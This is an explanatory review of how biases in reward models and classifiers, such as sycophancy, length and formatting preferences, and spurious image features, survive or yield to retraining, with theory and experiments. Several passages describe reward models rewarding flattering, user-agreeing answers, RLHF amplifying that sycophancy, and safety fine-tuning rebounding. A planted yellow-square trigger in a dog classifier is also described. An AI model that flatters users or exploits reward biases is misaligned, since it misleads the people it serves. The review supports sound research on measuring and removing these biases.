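# How learned biases in reward models and classifiers respond to counter-evidence and debiasing

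## What are reward models and classifiers, and what does it mean for one to be biased?

A classifier is a neural network that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "waterbird" or "landbird" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A reward model is a neural network that gives an answer a numerical score. Developers train it to predict which of two answers people prefer. They mainly use it to train chatbots, where its scores replace human judgements that would be too slow and expensive to collect for every answer.

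Reward models and classifiers both learn from examples, and both can learn the wrong thing from them. A bird classifier may rely on the water behind the bird. A reward model may score long answers above short ones, or show sycophancy by scoring answers that agree with or flatter the user above correct ones. A network has a learned bias if its output systematically depends on a feature that should not affect it, or if it has kept a leaning from an earlier stage of training. The obvious remedy is to train the network further on data that do not support the bias. How well this works depends on the kind of bias and on what the new data contain, and researchers use both "bias" and "contrary data" to mean several different things.

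### Training on labels and on comparisons

A classifier turns an input into one number per category and converts these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. Training compares the probabilities with the correct label through the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is

loss = −log p(correct category)

A probability of 0.9 on the right category gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. With two categories, labelled y = 1 and y = 0, the loss is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where p is the predicted probability that y = 1. An optimiser changes the network's weights in small steps that lower the average loss over the training set. The loss does not depend on the reason for a prediction. If nearly every waterbird in the training set has water behind it, weights that respond to water lower the loss almost as much as weights that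 respond to the bird.

The training data for a reward model are preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. To get from comparisons to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual formula from it. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers item A to item B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives

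P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts a 0.82 probability that a person prefers A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose A and 1.70 if the annotator chose B. This is cross-entropy again, with the annotator's choice as the label.

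The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 0.82. Since both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, adding a constant to all the scores for that prompt would fit the comparisons equally well. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes a more troublesome ambiguity, which is that many different reward functions can explain the same preference data, however much of it is collected, and in some of them a feature that should not matter looks just like one that should.

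Developers usually build a reward model by taking a base model, a pretrained network that can already predict text, and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new and usually smaller data. In the standard construction that Lambert describes, the base model processes the prompt and the answer, and a small linear layer called the reward head converts the final hidden state at the last token into one number. That hidden state is a representation, the vector of internal activations that a network computes for an input before its final output. Most developers make a single pass over the preference data to avoid overfitting. The reward head is therefore new, while the layers beneath it start with the base model's weights and change only during that pass.

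### From scores to behaviour

A reward model affects users through a policy, the language model that produces the answers. The simplest way to apply the scores is best-of-N, which draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This selection can turn a mild tendency into a near certainty. If a policy flatters the user in a fifth of its answers, and the reward model always scores those answers above the rest, best-of-16 returns a flattering answer with probability 1 − 0.8^16, or about 97 percent.

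Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this extreme case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. For each answer, let g be 1 if it has some trait and 0 otherwise, and let U be the share of the policy's answers that score no higher. Best-of-N changes the trait's frequency by exactly N times the covariance of g with U^(N−1). The trait becomes more common when answers with it are over-represented near the top of the score range.

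The other way is to train the policy itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, raises the policy's average reward while a penalty holds it close to a reference policy, normally the same model before this stage. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. This problem has an exact solution:

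π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy π* gives answer y to prompt x with a probability proportional to the reference probability times exp(reward / β), and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Actual training only approximates this policy. Shapira and colleagues write the exponent as β times the reward, so a large β means strong optimisation in their paper but weak optimisation in the formula above.

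A small bias in a reward model can have a large effect on the trained policy. For example, two answers might have equal merit and equal probability under the reference policy, but a learned bias adds 0.5 to the score of one. The bias looks harmless in a comparison test, where a gap of 0.5 corresponds to a 62 percent preference. But the trained policy produces the favoured answer 1.65 times as often as the other when β = 1, and 148 times as often when β = 0.1. Lamparth and colleagues note that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still yield different policies.

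*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) solves the formula for the reward, giving β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and substitutes this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers can then train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy contains an implicit reward model, which carries any bias learned from the pairs.

Shapira and colleagues show that the shift under policy training scales with p(1 − p), where p is the share of the reference policy's answers that have the trait. This limits the amplification, since the shift is small when the reference policy almost never flatters.

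### Three things called bias

In work on classifiers, bias most often means reliance on a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine the right answer. A standard example is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs on which researchers train classifiers to recognise blond hair. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) reports that about 94 percent of the blond images show women, so a network can do well by recognising women. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) uses negation words as another example, because they are linked to the label "contradiction" in MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs.

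Lamparth and colleagues formally define a feature as spurious for reward models if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the other features of the answer are known. The definition is relative to a particular collection of prompts and answers, and real features seldom fit it cleanly. For example, a longer answer is sometimes better because it covers more. Length is then partly informative, so a debiasing step that removes all dependence on it discards useful information.

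A reward model can also inherit a bias from its base model, even if nothing in the preference data would produce it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data but built on different base models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The paper reports a matching difference in the probabilities that the pretrained Gemma and Llama models assign to such words.

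A reward model can also be biased because it accurately predicts the choices of biased annotators. If annotators favour answers that agree with the user, the model learns to favour agreement too. Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to this source, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) starts from the same premise, that a reward model can absorb the annotators' bias and policy training can then amplify it. This bias is not an error under the reward model's own loss, and more comparisons from the same annotators would confirm it. Calling it a bias therefore requires a standard from outside the data, such as factual accuracy.

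Actual cases can mix these. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used list-style formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time; when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 percent. The study then compared reward models with fresh human judgements on test pairs that differed mainly in one feature. The models mostly agreed with people on formatting, so that bias looks largely copied from human preferences. On jargon, they disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs, which looks more like training turned a slight preference in the data into a rule.

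### Encoded and used

A network can encode information that does not affect its output. A reward head computes the score as w·h plus a constant, where h is the representation and w is the head's weights. If h encodes politeness along a direction v, moving h by one unit along v changes the score by w·v. When w·v is zero, h still encodes politeness, but politeness has no effect on the score.

Researchers test whether a network's representation encodes a property by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the representation alone. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) identifies the disconnect between the probe and the original network as a main weakness of this method. A successful probe shows that the property can be extracted from the representation, but the network may not use that property.

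To test whether a network uses the information it encodes, researchers have to intervene on it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) repeatedly trained linear probes for a property, projected out the directions the probes found, and measured how much worse the network then did at its own task. They used BERT, a language model that predicts words, which began at about 94 percent accuracy. Removing coarse part-of-speech information cut this to 62 percent, while removing the same number of random directions, as a control for the damage any removal would do, left it at 90. Information about where phrases begin was also easy to extract (the probe scored 85 percent, against 59 for always guessing the more common label), yet removing it left accuracy at 94 percent. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not reliably predict the damage from removal. The method finds only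 linearly encoded information, and it can remove correlated properties along with the target. To check for that, the researchers gave the network back the true value of the property and retrained the later layers. For coarse part of speech, accuracy recovered fully, so the loss of that property was enough to account for the damage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) pairs this method with a complementary test, activation patching, in which researchers copy part of one input's representation into another's and see whether the output changes accordingly.

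A model can encode a feature without using it, which can both help and hinder debiasing. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that bird classifiers that rely heavily on the background still represent the bird's own features almost as well as networks trained without the misleading backgrounds. By the same logic, a bias can disappear from the output while the representation still encodes the feature behind it, and changing only the last layer could bring that feature back into use.

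### Four kinds of counter-evidence

Counter-evidence means training data that either do not support a bias or contradict it, and these two kinds of data are quite different. Suppose a toy reward model scores an answer as r = a·q + b·f, where q is the answer's quality and f is 1 if it uses a bulleted list and 0 otherwise. A positive b is a bias toward bulleted lists. For a preference pair, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score is a·(q_chosen − q_rejected) + b·(f_chosen − f_rejected).

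- The feature may be absent. Either no answer uses a list or both answers in each pair do, so b cancels out of the loss and training puts no pressure on it, whatever its value. In a real network, where features share weights, some indirect pressure may remain. The equivalent for a bird classifier is a set of photographs with plain grey backgrounds.
- The feature may be unrelated to the label. The chosen answer has the list in half of the mixed pairs and the rejected answer has it in the other half. With b = 1.5 and equal quality, the loss alternates between 0.20 and 1.70 and averages 0.95. With b = 0 it is 0.69 throughout, so the data favour dropping the bias.
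- The feature may point the wrong way, with the list usually in the rejected answer. The loss then goes on falling as b passes below zero. Enough of this data can produce overcorrection, a debiasing step that creates the opposite bias or removes useful information.
- The data may consist of statements that the belief is wrong, such as a text asserting that lists do not make an answer better. An image classifier has no means of taking this in. A language model can train on it, but as text to predict, and whether that alters the scores it gives to answers is an empirical matter.

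A corrective example is a training example made or chosen to contradict a particular bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs in which neither answer showed the unwanted feature. They had a language model, GPT-4o, rewrite the rejected answer to add the feature, and kept the original chosen answer as the winner. They then trained on these new pairs, in which only the rejected answer had the feature.

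An ordinary training set may contain some counter-evidence by accident, like the 6 percent of blond people in CelebA who are men, or it may contain none. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) includes the case where certain combinations of label and feature never occur in training, and the goal is to perform well on test data in which the correlation has weakened or reversed. In that case, the classifier has no training examples that separate the feature from the right answer.

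### How researchers measure a bias

Skew rate and miscalibration rate come from Bharadwaj and colleagues. Both use pairs of answers in which one answer has more of a feature than the other, and the two are otherwise as similar as rewriting allows.

skew rate = share of pairs in which the model scores the version with more of the feature higher

miscalibration rate = share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's

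A high skew rate should be compared with the human skew rate, because people may share the preference. The reward models favoured the list-formatted version in 89.5 percent of pairs, for example, but people liked it too. Models and people can also have equal skew rates while disagreeing on individual pairs. If a model picks the jargon-heavy version in 50 pairs out of 100 and people pick it only in the other 50, the skew rates match but the miscalibration rate is 100 percent. ("Miscalibration" here means disagreement with people, rather than the usual mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy.) The human rates are based on 100 pairs per feature with three judgements each, so the sampling error on a rate near one half is about five percentage points. Because miscalibration is measured against the human majority, it doesn't include biases that the model shares with those judges.

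The usual measure for classifiers is worst-group accuracy. Researchers divide the test set into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report the lowest accuracy in any group. If a test set has 940 blond women and 60 blond men, and a classifier gets every woman right and every man wrong, its accuracy on blond people is 94 percent but its worst-group accuracy is zero. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, also lists bias-conflicting accuracy, which covers only groups identified in advance as going against the correlation, typically the minority groups in training. Both measures require someone to have already identified the spurious feature and labelled the test images for it.

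Reward-length correlation is the correlation between an answer's score and its length. It is often computed on ranks (Spearman's version), where 0 means no monotonic relation and 1 means a perfect one. It does not isolate the effect of length. For example, in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.27 on a general benchmark for a recent reward model, even though they class it among those that penalise wordiness when correctness stays fixed.

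The correlation between length and score also depends on which answers are compared. A pooled correlation mixes answers to different prompts, while a within-prompt correlation compares only answers to the same prompt. A request for an essay may draw long answers with high scores, and a request for a date may draw short answers with low scores. The pooled correlation is then positive even if the shorter answer scores higher within each prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain the average score of each prompt, so part of the pooled correlation may reflect score differences between prompts that training did not determine. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-N, which chooses among answers to a single prompt.

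## Why can training on contrary data leave a bias in place?

Training changes a network's weights only through the gradient of the loss. A bias can therefore survive training on contrary data if the gradient never changes the weights that produce it, or if the gradient shrinks away before those weights reach zero. A linear model shows both effects exactly. For networks with several layers, researchers have proved some results and seen others only in simulations. Researchers studying language models have separately proposed that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards their pretraining data.

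### Features missing from the new data

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain the first effect with a linear classifier, trained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned on a small one. If w is the vector of weights, x an input and y its label (0 or 1), the gradient for one example is

gradient = (sigmoid(w·x) − y) · x

The part in brackets is a single number, the error on that example, so each step moves w by a multiple of x. A whole training run therefore moves w by a weighted sum of the new inputs, which lies in their span. If a direction v is perpendicular to every new input, fine-tuning doesn't change w·v. Salman and colleagues assume fewer examples than input dimensions, which guarantees that such directions exist. They can also exist with a large dataset, even one with a million inputs, if every input is zero along v.

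Take a classifier with a weight of 1 on the true feature and 2 on a spurious one. The true feature is +1 for one category and −1 for the other, and so is the spurious feature when it agrees with the label. If the two features disagree, the spurious one wins and the classifier gets the input wrong. Now fine-tune it with a learning rate of 0.1, using the whole dataset at each step. The spurious weight then depends on how the spurious feature appears in the new data:

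| Steps | Feature absent (always 0) | Feature random with respect to the label | Feature always opposite to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.11 | −1.14 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.012 | −2.30 |

When the spurious feature is absent from the training examples, its weight gets no update. The weight on the true feature grows and passes 2 after about 57 steps. From then on the classifier is right even when the two features disagree, so the bias would not show up in an accuracy test. But switching the spurious feature from −1 to +1 still raises the score by 4, as it did at the start. If this were a reward model, a policy could still gain those 4 points by switching the feature on.

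When the spurious feature is random, half the examples in the first category have a score of 3 and an error of 0.05, while the other half have a score of −1 and an error of 0.73. The larger errors account for most of the average, so the first training step lowers the spurious weight by 0.034 and raises the true weight by 0.039.

The reward head of a reward model follows the same rule if the layers beneath it stay fixed. Its gradient on a preference pair is (p − 1)(h_chosen − h_rejected), where p is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice and each h is an answer's representation. Training moves the head only within the span of these differences, so a feature that both answers share in every pair cancels out, as if it were absent.

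The result is exact only for plain gradient steps. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would reduce the spurious weight even if no training example contained the feature. In a network with several trainable layers, new data can also change how the lower layers represent a feature that never appears in that data. The argument then describes only a tendency, though Salman and colleagues found that planted biases often survived fine-tuning of entire image networks.

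### Saturation

The column for random data in the table shows the second effect, saturation. By step 17 the classifier gets every training example right, but the spurious weight is still about 1.5. The weight keeps falling, but ever more slowly, because the gradient is proportional to the error and confident correct predictions have almost no error. After 1,000 steps the average loss is 0.009, and cutting the remaining weight to a tenth takes roughly ten times as many steps. A developer who stops when accuracy levels off, or after a single pass over the data, can leave much of the bias in place even though the data were suitable for removing it.

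Saturation also affects which features a network learns. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for when frequent features use up the gradient that rarer ones would need. In its example, a network trained on altered photographs of cats and dogs learned to separate them by light intensity and failed to learn rarer details such as whiskers. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of this for a linearised network, which approximates a network's output as a linear function of its weights. With two categories and two features that share training examples, strengthening the dominant feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. In the paper's experiment, a small nonlinear network trained on points that a straight line could barely separate relied on one coordinate and neglected the other. Longer training, dropout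 and weight decay did not change this.

A model can fit contrary examples so closely that they have little further effect on training, yet still keep its bias. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 input values each. One value always matched the label. A second, the shortcut, was ten times as large but matched the label in only 90 percent of cases, so about 100 examples contradicted it. The other 298 values were noise. After 50,000 passes the training loss was around one billionth, but the classifier was right less than 40 percent of the time on test data in which the shortcut usually pointed the wrong way. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and in effect memorised the exceptions through their noise values.

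Puli and colleagues prove that this result extends beyond a single run. On data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent on cross-entropy tends towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, where the margin is the score in favour of the correct label. A large shortcut needs only a small weight. Memorising the exceptions also takes only small weights, because the margin it adds on those examples grows with the number of noise values, while the disturbance to other examples grows only with the square root of that number. The theorem requires few enough exceptions (under a tenth of the data), enough noise values and a large enough shortcut. It can hold even when the classifier has fewer weights than there are training examples.

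This theorem covers only training from scratch. A fine-tuned model that already relies on the shortcut starts nearer to the bad solution, so the same danger seems at least as likely there. In the same linear setting with fewer weights than examples, a classifier that gives every example the same margin must rely on the true feature alone. Puli and colleagues therefore designed losses that rise again once a margin passes a target, which penalizes very confident predictions based on the shortcut.

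### Simplicity bias

A spurious feature is often easier to learn than the right one. Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions of the input and neglect more complex features, even when the complex features predict the label equally well or better. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, describes an earlier experiment in which each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. Zeros were always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Either half was enough to identify the category, but the trained network used only the digit.

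In Du's own experiment, the digit narrowed down the label but did not determine it. The label always matched the photograph, and in training the digit 1 appeared only with cars and cats. When Du later put a 1 beside pictures of every kind, the network labelled 99.7 percent of them as cars or cats, including 99 percent of the dogs as cats. It still used the photograph, but only to choose between the two labels that had accompanied the digit. A feature can thus restrict a network's answers without fully determining them, and overall accuracy would not reveal that pattern.

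Simplicity bias and saturation reinforce each other. If a network learns the simple feature first, it soon fits most of the examples, which then supply little gradient for learning anything else.

### A theorem for two-layer networks

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a version of this account for a small nonlinear network. Each input is a string of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither value predicts the label on its own, so the network has to combine them. They call this signal quadratic because the label is minus the product of the two values. The third value is the spurious feature. It equals the label except in a share λ of the examples, and these exceptions are the counter-evidence. The remaining values are noise.

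The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse ordinary training of both layers on fresh batches of data. Three things happen in turn:

1. Within a very short time, each neuron's weight on the spurious value takes the same sign as the neuron's output weight.
2. The spurious weights then grow exponentially. The signal weights grow at a similar multiplicative rate, but the extra push they receive at each step is smaller by a factor of about √d, so they fall far behind.
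3. The network becomes confident on the examples where the spurious value is right. Their errors shrink, which slows the spurious weights and suppresses the signal weights exponentially.

In the last stage, saturation occurs again, this time in a nonlinear network. According to the theorem, after roughly as much data as the network would need to learn XOR alone, its accuracy approaches 100 percent on examples that agree with the spurious feature and zero on those that contradict it. This holds only when the correlation is nearly perfect. Formally, λ must shrink faster than 1/log(d) as the inputs get longer, so that the share of contrary examples approaches zero.

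When contrary examples make up a fixed share of the data, the results are more hopeful, though the proof is much weaker. The spurious weights can grow until the network is so confident that its large errors on the contrary examples outweigh its tiny errors on the rest. The spurious weights then start to fall. In simulations with 100 input values and ten neurons, several neurons picked up the XOR signal around step 500, given a large enough λ. The spurious feature remained, but neurons with large signal weights had small spurious weights and vice versa, so the network had split into two separate subnetworks.

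For this case LaBonte and Muthukumar prove only an idealised lemma about a single neuron. It starts with the spurious weight at its resting level √g and a small signal weight s, and ignores the signal's effect on the margins. The signal then overtakes the spurious weight at

time = log(√g / s) / [2λ(1 − λ)g], where g = log((1 − λ)/λ)

Time here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Starting from s = 0.01, the crossing comes at a time of about 12.6 if 10 percent of the examples are contrary and about 59 if 1 percent are, so reducing the share of contrary examples to a tenth makes the crossing take nearly five times as long.

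The paper proves that a spurious feature holds back the right one and, in the extreme case, suppresses it. The evidence that networks retain the spurious feature and split into subnetworks comes from simulations. The setting is also narrow, with two-layer networks, binary inputs, one signal and one spurious feature, and small random initial weights. The theorem therefore does not address fine-tuning a network that already has a bias.

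### Why a learned feature may persist

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had reported the same pattern two years earlier, mostly from experiments. They trained networks on artificial features of adjustable difficulty. In one example, the spurious feature was the product of 4 input values and the right feature was the product of 10. The right feature took longer to emerge when the spurious one was easier or more strongly correlated with the label, but it did eventually emerge, even when the two agreed in 99 percent of examples. Their analysis suggests how large the delay can be. Once part of the network has learned the spurious feature as well as possible, the gradient towards the right one falls to 4q(1 − q) of its normal size, where q is the share of examples in which the two agree. That is 36 percent at q = 0.9 and 4 percent at q = 0.99.

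They too found separate groups of neurons for the two features. At high q, the spurious group kept its weights long after the network had learned the right feature, even with regularisation. At q of about 0.6, the spurious group shrank during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations match these results at least in part, since the spurious weights also fell but did not reach zero.

Saturation is only part of the reason for this persistence. Suppose one subnetwork contributes a margin c from the right feature and the other contributes s from the spurious one, with s counting against the correct label whenever the features disagree. Qiu and colleagues write the loss as

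loss = −q log sigmoid(c + s) − (1 − q) log sigmoid(c − s)

Suppose a network is already very confident for the right reason (c = 5). If the spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of examples (q = 0.9), the loss is lowest when the network's reliance on that feature, s, is 1.1. The best value falls to 0.2 if q = 0.6 and to 0 if q = 0.5. While the correlation remains in the data, some reliance on the spurious feature lowers the loss, so further training on the same mixture does not drive s to zero. Balanced data move the optimum to zero, and this is how Qiu and colleagues explain why retraining only the last layer on such data works.

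This argument assumes that the two subnetworks stay separate. Qiu and colleagues say that proving this looks particularly hard, and LaBonte and Muthukumar have not proved it either. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), which gives a theory of a debiasing method, explicitly assumes the separation, with one subnetwork for the right feature and one for each spurious feature. Networks also don't always learn the spurious feature first. When Qiu and colleagues used features that networks learn in stages, the right and spurious features developed together. Debiasing methods that identify contrary examples from an early network's mistakes then picked out the wrong examples.

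### Elasticity

The theories so far concern features that a network learned from labelled examples. A leaning inherited from a base model comes instead from a vast amount of ordinary text, and Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that the volume of that text helps explain why the leaning persists. They use the term elasticity for a fine-tuned language model's resistance to moving away from its pretraining distribution and its tendency to move back after further fine-tuning.

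Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compressor of data, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it compactly. In their theory, the model is trained on a large pretraining dataset, then on a much smaller alignment dataset meant to make it safe and helpful, and then on a still smaller third dataset that disturbs the result. As the third dataset grows, the model's fit to the alignment data changes faster than its fit to the pretraining data, by a factor on the order of the ratio of pretraining data to alignment data. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as fast, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

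The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The datasets must be disjoint, independent and of very unequal size. The probabilities of different responses must follow a Pareto distribution, with many rare responses and a few common ones, and with the same parameters in every dataset. Ji and colleagues name this as the theory's main limitation. A more serious gap for the present question is that the theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets *jointly*, whereas fine-tuning happens in sequence, usually without the pretraining data. The theorem does not include gradient steps or the order of training, so it cannot by itself explain why a model should return to data it is no longer trained on.

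The experiments are therefore the better evidence. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three successive checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones and later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, though the gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). To test the return, or rebound, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more of the positive or safe examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster before levelling off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

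*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) offers a different explanation that follows training step by step. It splits each change in a model's behaviour into a driving force, which depends on the new data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current outputs. The rebound works in both directions. Models fine-tuned into broadly harmful behaviour also lost it within a few steps of benign training. Narrow training data made the rebound stronger. Safety training on answers that all followed one template wore off faster than safety training on varied answers, even when the later data had nothing to do with safety.

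Huang and colleagues also found that training can leave a trace that does not show in a model's behaviour. They trained models towards a behaviour, reversed it until the models scored about the same as at the start, and then trained towards it again. The longer the original training had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. They note that elasticity does not account for this, because the starting scores matched. They relate the trace to a known result for linear models, in which later training does not change any part of the weights outside the span of the later data. On this reading, the trace persists for a similar reason to the spurious weight that stayed at 2. Their theory assumes that the way examples influence one another stays fairly stable during fine-tuning, and they tested it only on supervised fine-tuning with limited data.

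Applying either account to reward models is an inference, because both concern the probabilities that a language model assigns to text. A reward model instead outputs a score from a new reward head and learns from comparisons. Ji and colleagues repeated the rebound experiment with Direct Preference Optimization, but they still measured the text that the policy produced. The inherited preferences for "Love" and "Freedom" described in the first section are consistent with the idea that pretraining has a lasting effect, but they do not show that a reward model drifts back towards its base model after a correction.

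### What each theory predicts

The span argument gives the least reason to expect more data to help, because no number of examples helps if none of them varies the feature. If saturation is the cause, even suitable data should bring quickly diminishing returns, so a few examples that the model still gets wrong should help more than many it already gets right. In the XOR model, the share of contrary examples matters as well as their number. A larger share speeds up the learning of the right feature, while more data in the same proportions may leave the spurious one in place. If elasticity is the cause, a bias from pretraining should need more correction in models with more pretraining, and later fine-tuning could bring it back. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that such reversion comes disproportionately from training examples with large gradients,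 which are those that differ most from what the aligned model would predict. The analysis by Huang and colleagues implies that more varied data helps more than a larger amount of it.

When the lower layers are frozen, the span argument applies exactly to the last layer. That layer can learn to ignore a feature only if the new data vary it, and to use the right feature only if the frozen representation encodes it. If the two features had separate subnetworks, the last layer could ignore the spurious one by lowering its output weights, but the spurious subnetwork would remain intact. If the original correlation was perfect, the right feature may be poorly encoded, as Du found when retraining the last layer recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Unfreezing the lower layers should then help. The elasticity theorem applies to the model as a whole, so it gives no prediction about individual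 layers.

In the linear example, the outcome ranges from no change to an opposite bias, depending on the kind of counter-evidence. The loss that Qiu and colleagues analyse gives the same results as the linear example for random and reversed data, with a best spurious margin of zero at q = 0.5 and a negative one below that. It also implies that adding a few contrary examples to a biased dataset reduces the bias without eliminating it. The classifier theories deal only with labelled examples, so none of them covers a written statement that a bias is wrong. In the elasticity account, such a statement would count as a very small amount of extra text compared with the pretraining data.

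## Does retraining a classifier on contrary data remove its bias?

Two studies of image classifiers seem to disagree about whether retraining removes bias. Salman and colleagues planted biases in networks and found that the biases could persist through fine-tuning, in some cases even on data built to counteract them. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data removed much of a network's bias. Much of the disagreement can be explained by which layers each study retrained and whether the new data varied the biased feature at all, but one experiment still does not fit this explanation. Later work on retraining only the last layer suggests that the result also depends on what the network had already learned.

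### The yellow square

Salman and colleagues pasted a small yellow square onto some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They left the labels unchanged, so the square predicted the label "dog". They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers, on the altered collection and then fine-tuned it for other tasks, including CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories. None of the fine-tuning images had a square.

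They then added the square to test images and computed

attack success rate = P(wrong answer with the square | right answer without it)

A square can hide part of an object, so even an unbiased network makes some of these errors. The useful baseline is therefore a second network trained on ImageNet without squares.

When Salman and colleagues froze the lower layers and trained only a new last layer, the biased network had the higher attack success rate across a range of target datasets. Training all the layers narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Putting squares on more of the dogs made the original network more sensitive to them, but the sensitivity that remained after fine-tuning showed no clear relation to the number of dogs with squares. The strength of a bias before fine-tuning therefore did not reliably predict how much of it would survive.

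Next they built a debiased target set by adding squares at random to images of every category, so the square was unrelated to the label. Training on this set removed the bias when all the layers could change, but only part of it when just the last layer could.

Results from ResNet-18 may understate how well full fine-tuning usually works. Salman and colleagues repeated the basic test with other architectures, using CIFAR-10 images without squares. The bias again persisted after last-layer training, but when all layers were trainable, every other architecture seemed more robust than ResNet-18. These networks became less sensitive to a feature absent from the new data, which is consistent with the span argument because their lower layers could change.

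### People, faces and fences

A yellow square is an artificial feature, so Salman and colleagues also tested natural ones. They trained a network to tell dogs from cats on photographs in which people appeared with the dogs but not with the cats. They then fine-tuned it on 485 new photographs of each animal, all without people. The network remained highly sensitive to people whether they fine-tuned only the last layer or every layer, as expected when the new data leave the feature out.

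The experiment on faces is harder to explain. The network had to tell old faces from young ones in CelebA. In the 10,000 original training images, 80 percent of the old faces were men and 80 percent of the young faces were women. Each fine-tuning set also had 10,000 images, with equal numbers of old and young faces within each gender. One set contained only women, one was 80 percent women, and one had equal numbers of men and women. After either kind of fine-tuning on any of these sets, the network was still more sensitive to gender than a network whose original data had been balanced.

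The last set of tests examined biases that an ordinary ImageNet network had learned without anyone planting them. Such a network tends to label images with a yellow circle "tennis ball" and images with a chain-like pattern "chainlink fence". CIFAR-10 has neither category, but after the network was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, adding either pattern to the test images still skewed its predictions heavily towards particular categories. A network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch showed no such skew. Fine-tuning on 50,000 images did not remove the bias, presumably because so few of them contained anything like the two patterns.

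### Overwriting a bias with more or better data

Wang and Russakovsky wanted to know whether it matters which pretrained network a developer starts from. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify CelebA faces as men or women, which gave it strong gender features. As controls, they trained three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the layers of each network to recognise 11 other attributes, one at a time, with 1,024 images. Their measure of bias was the gap in false positive rates:

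gap = P(says "present" | absent, woman) − P(says "present" | absent, man)

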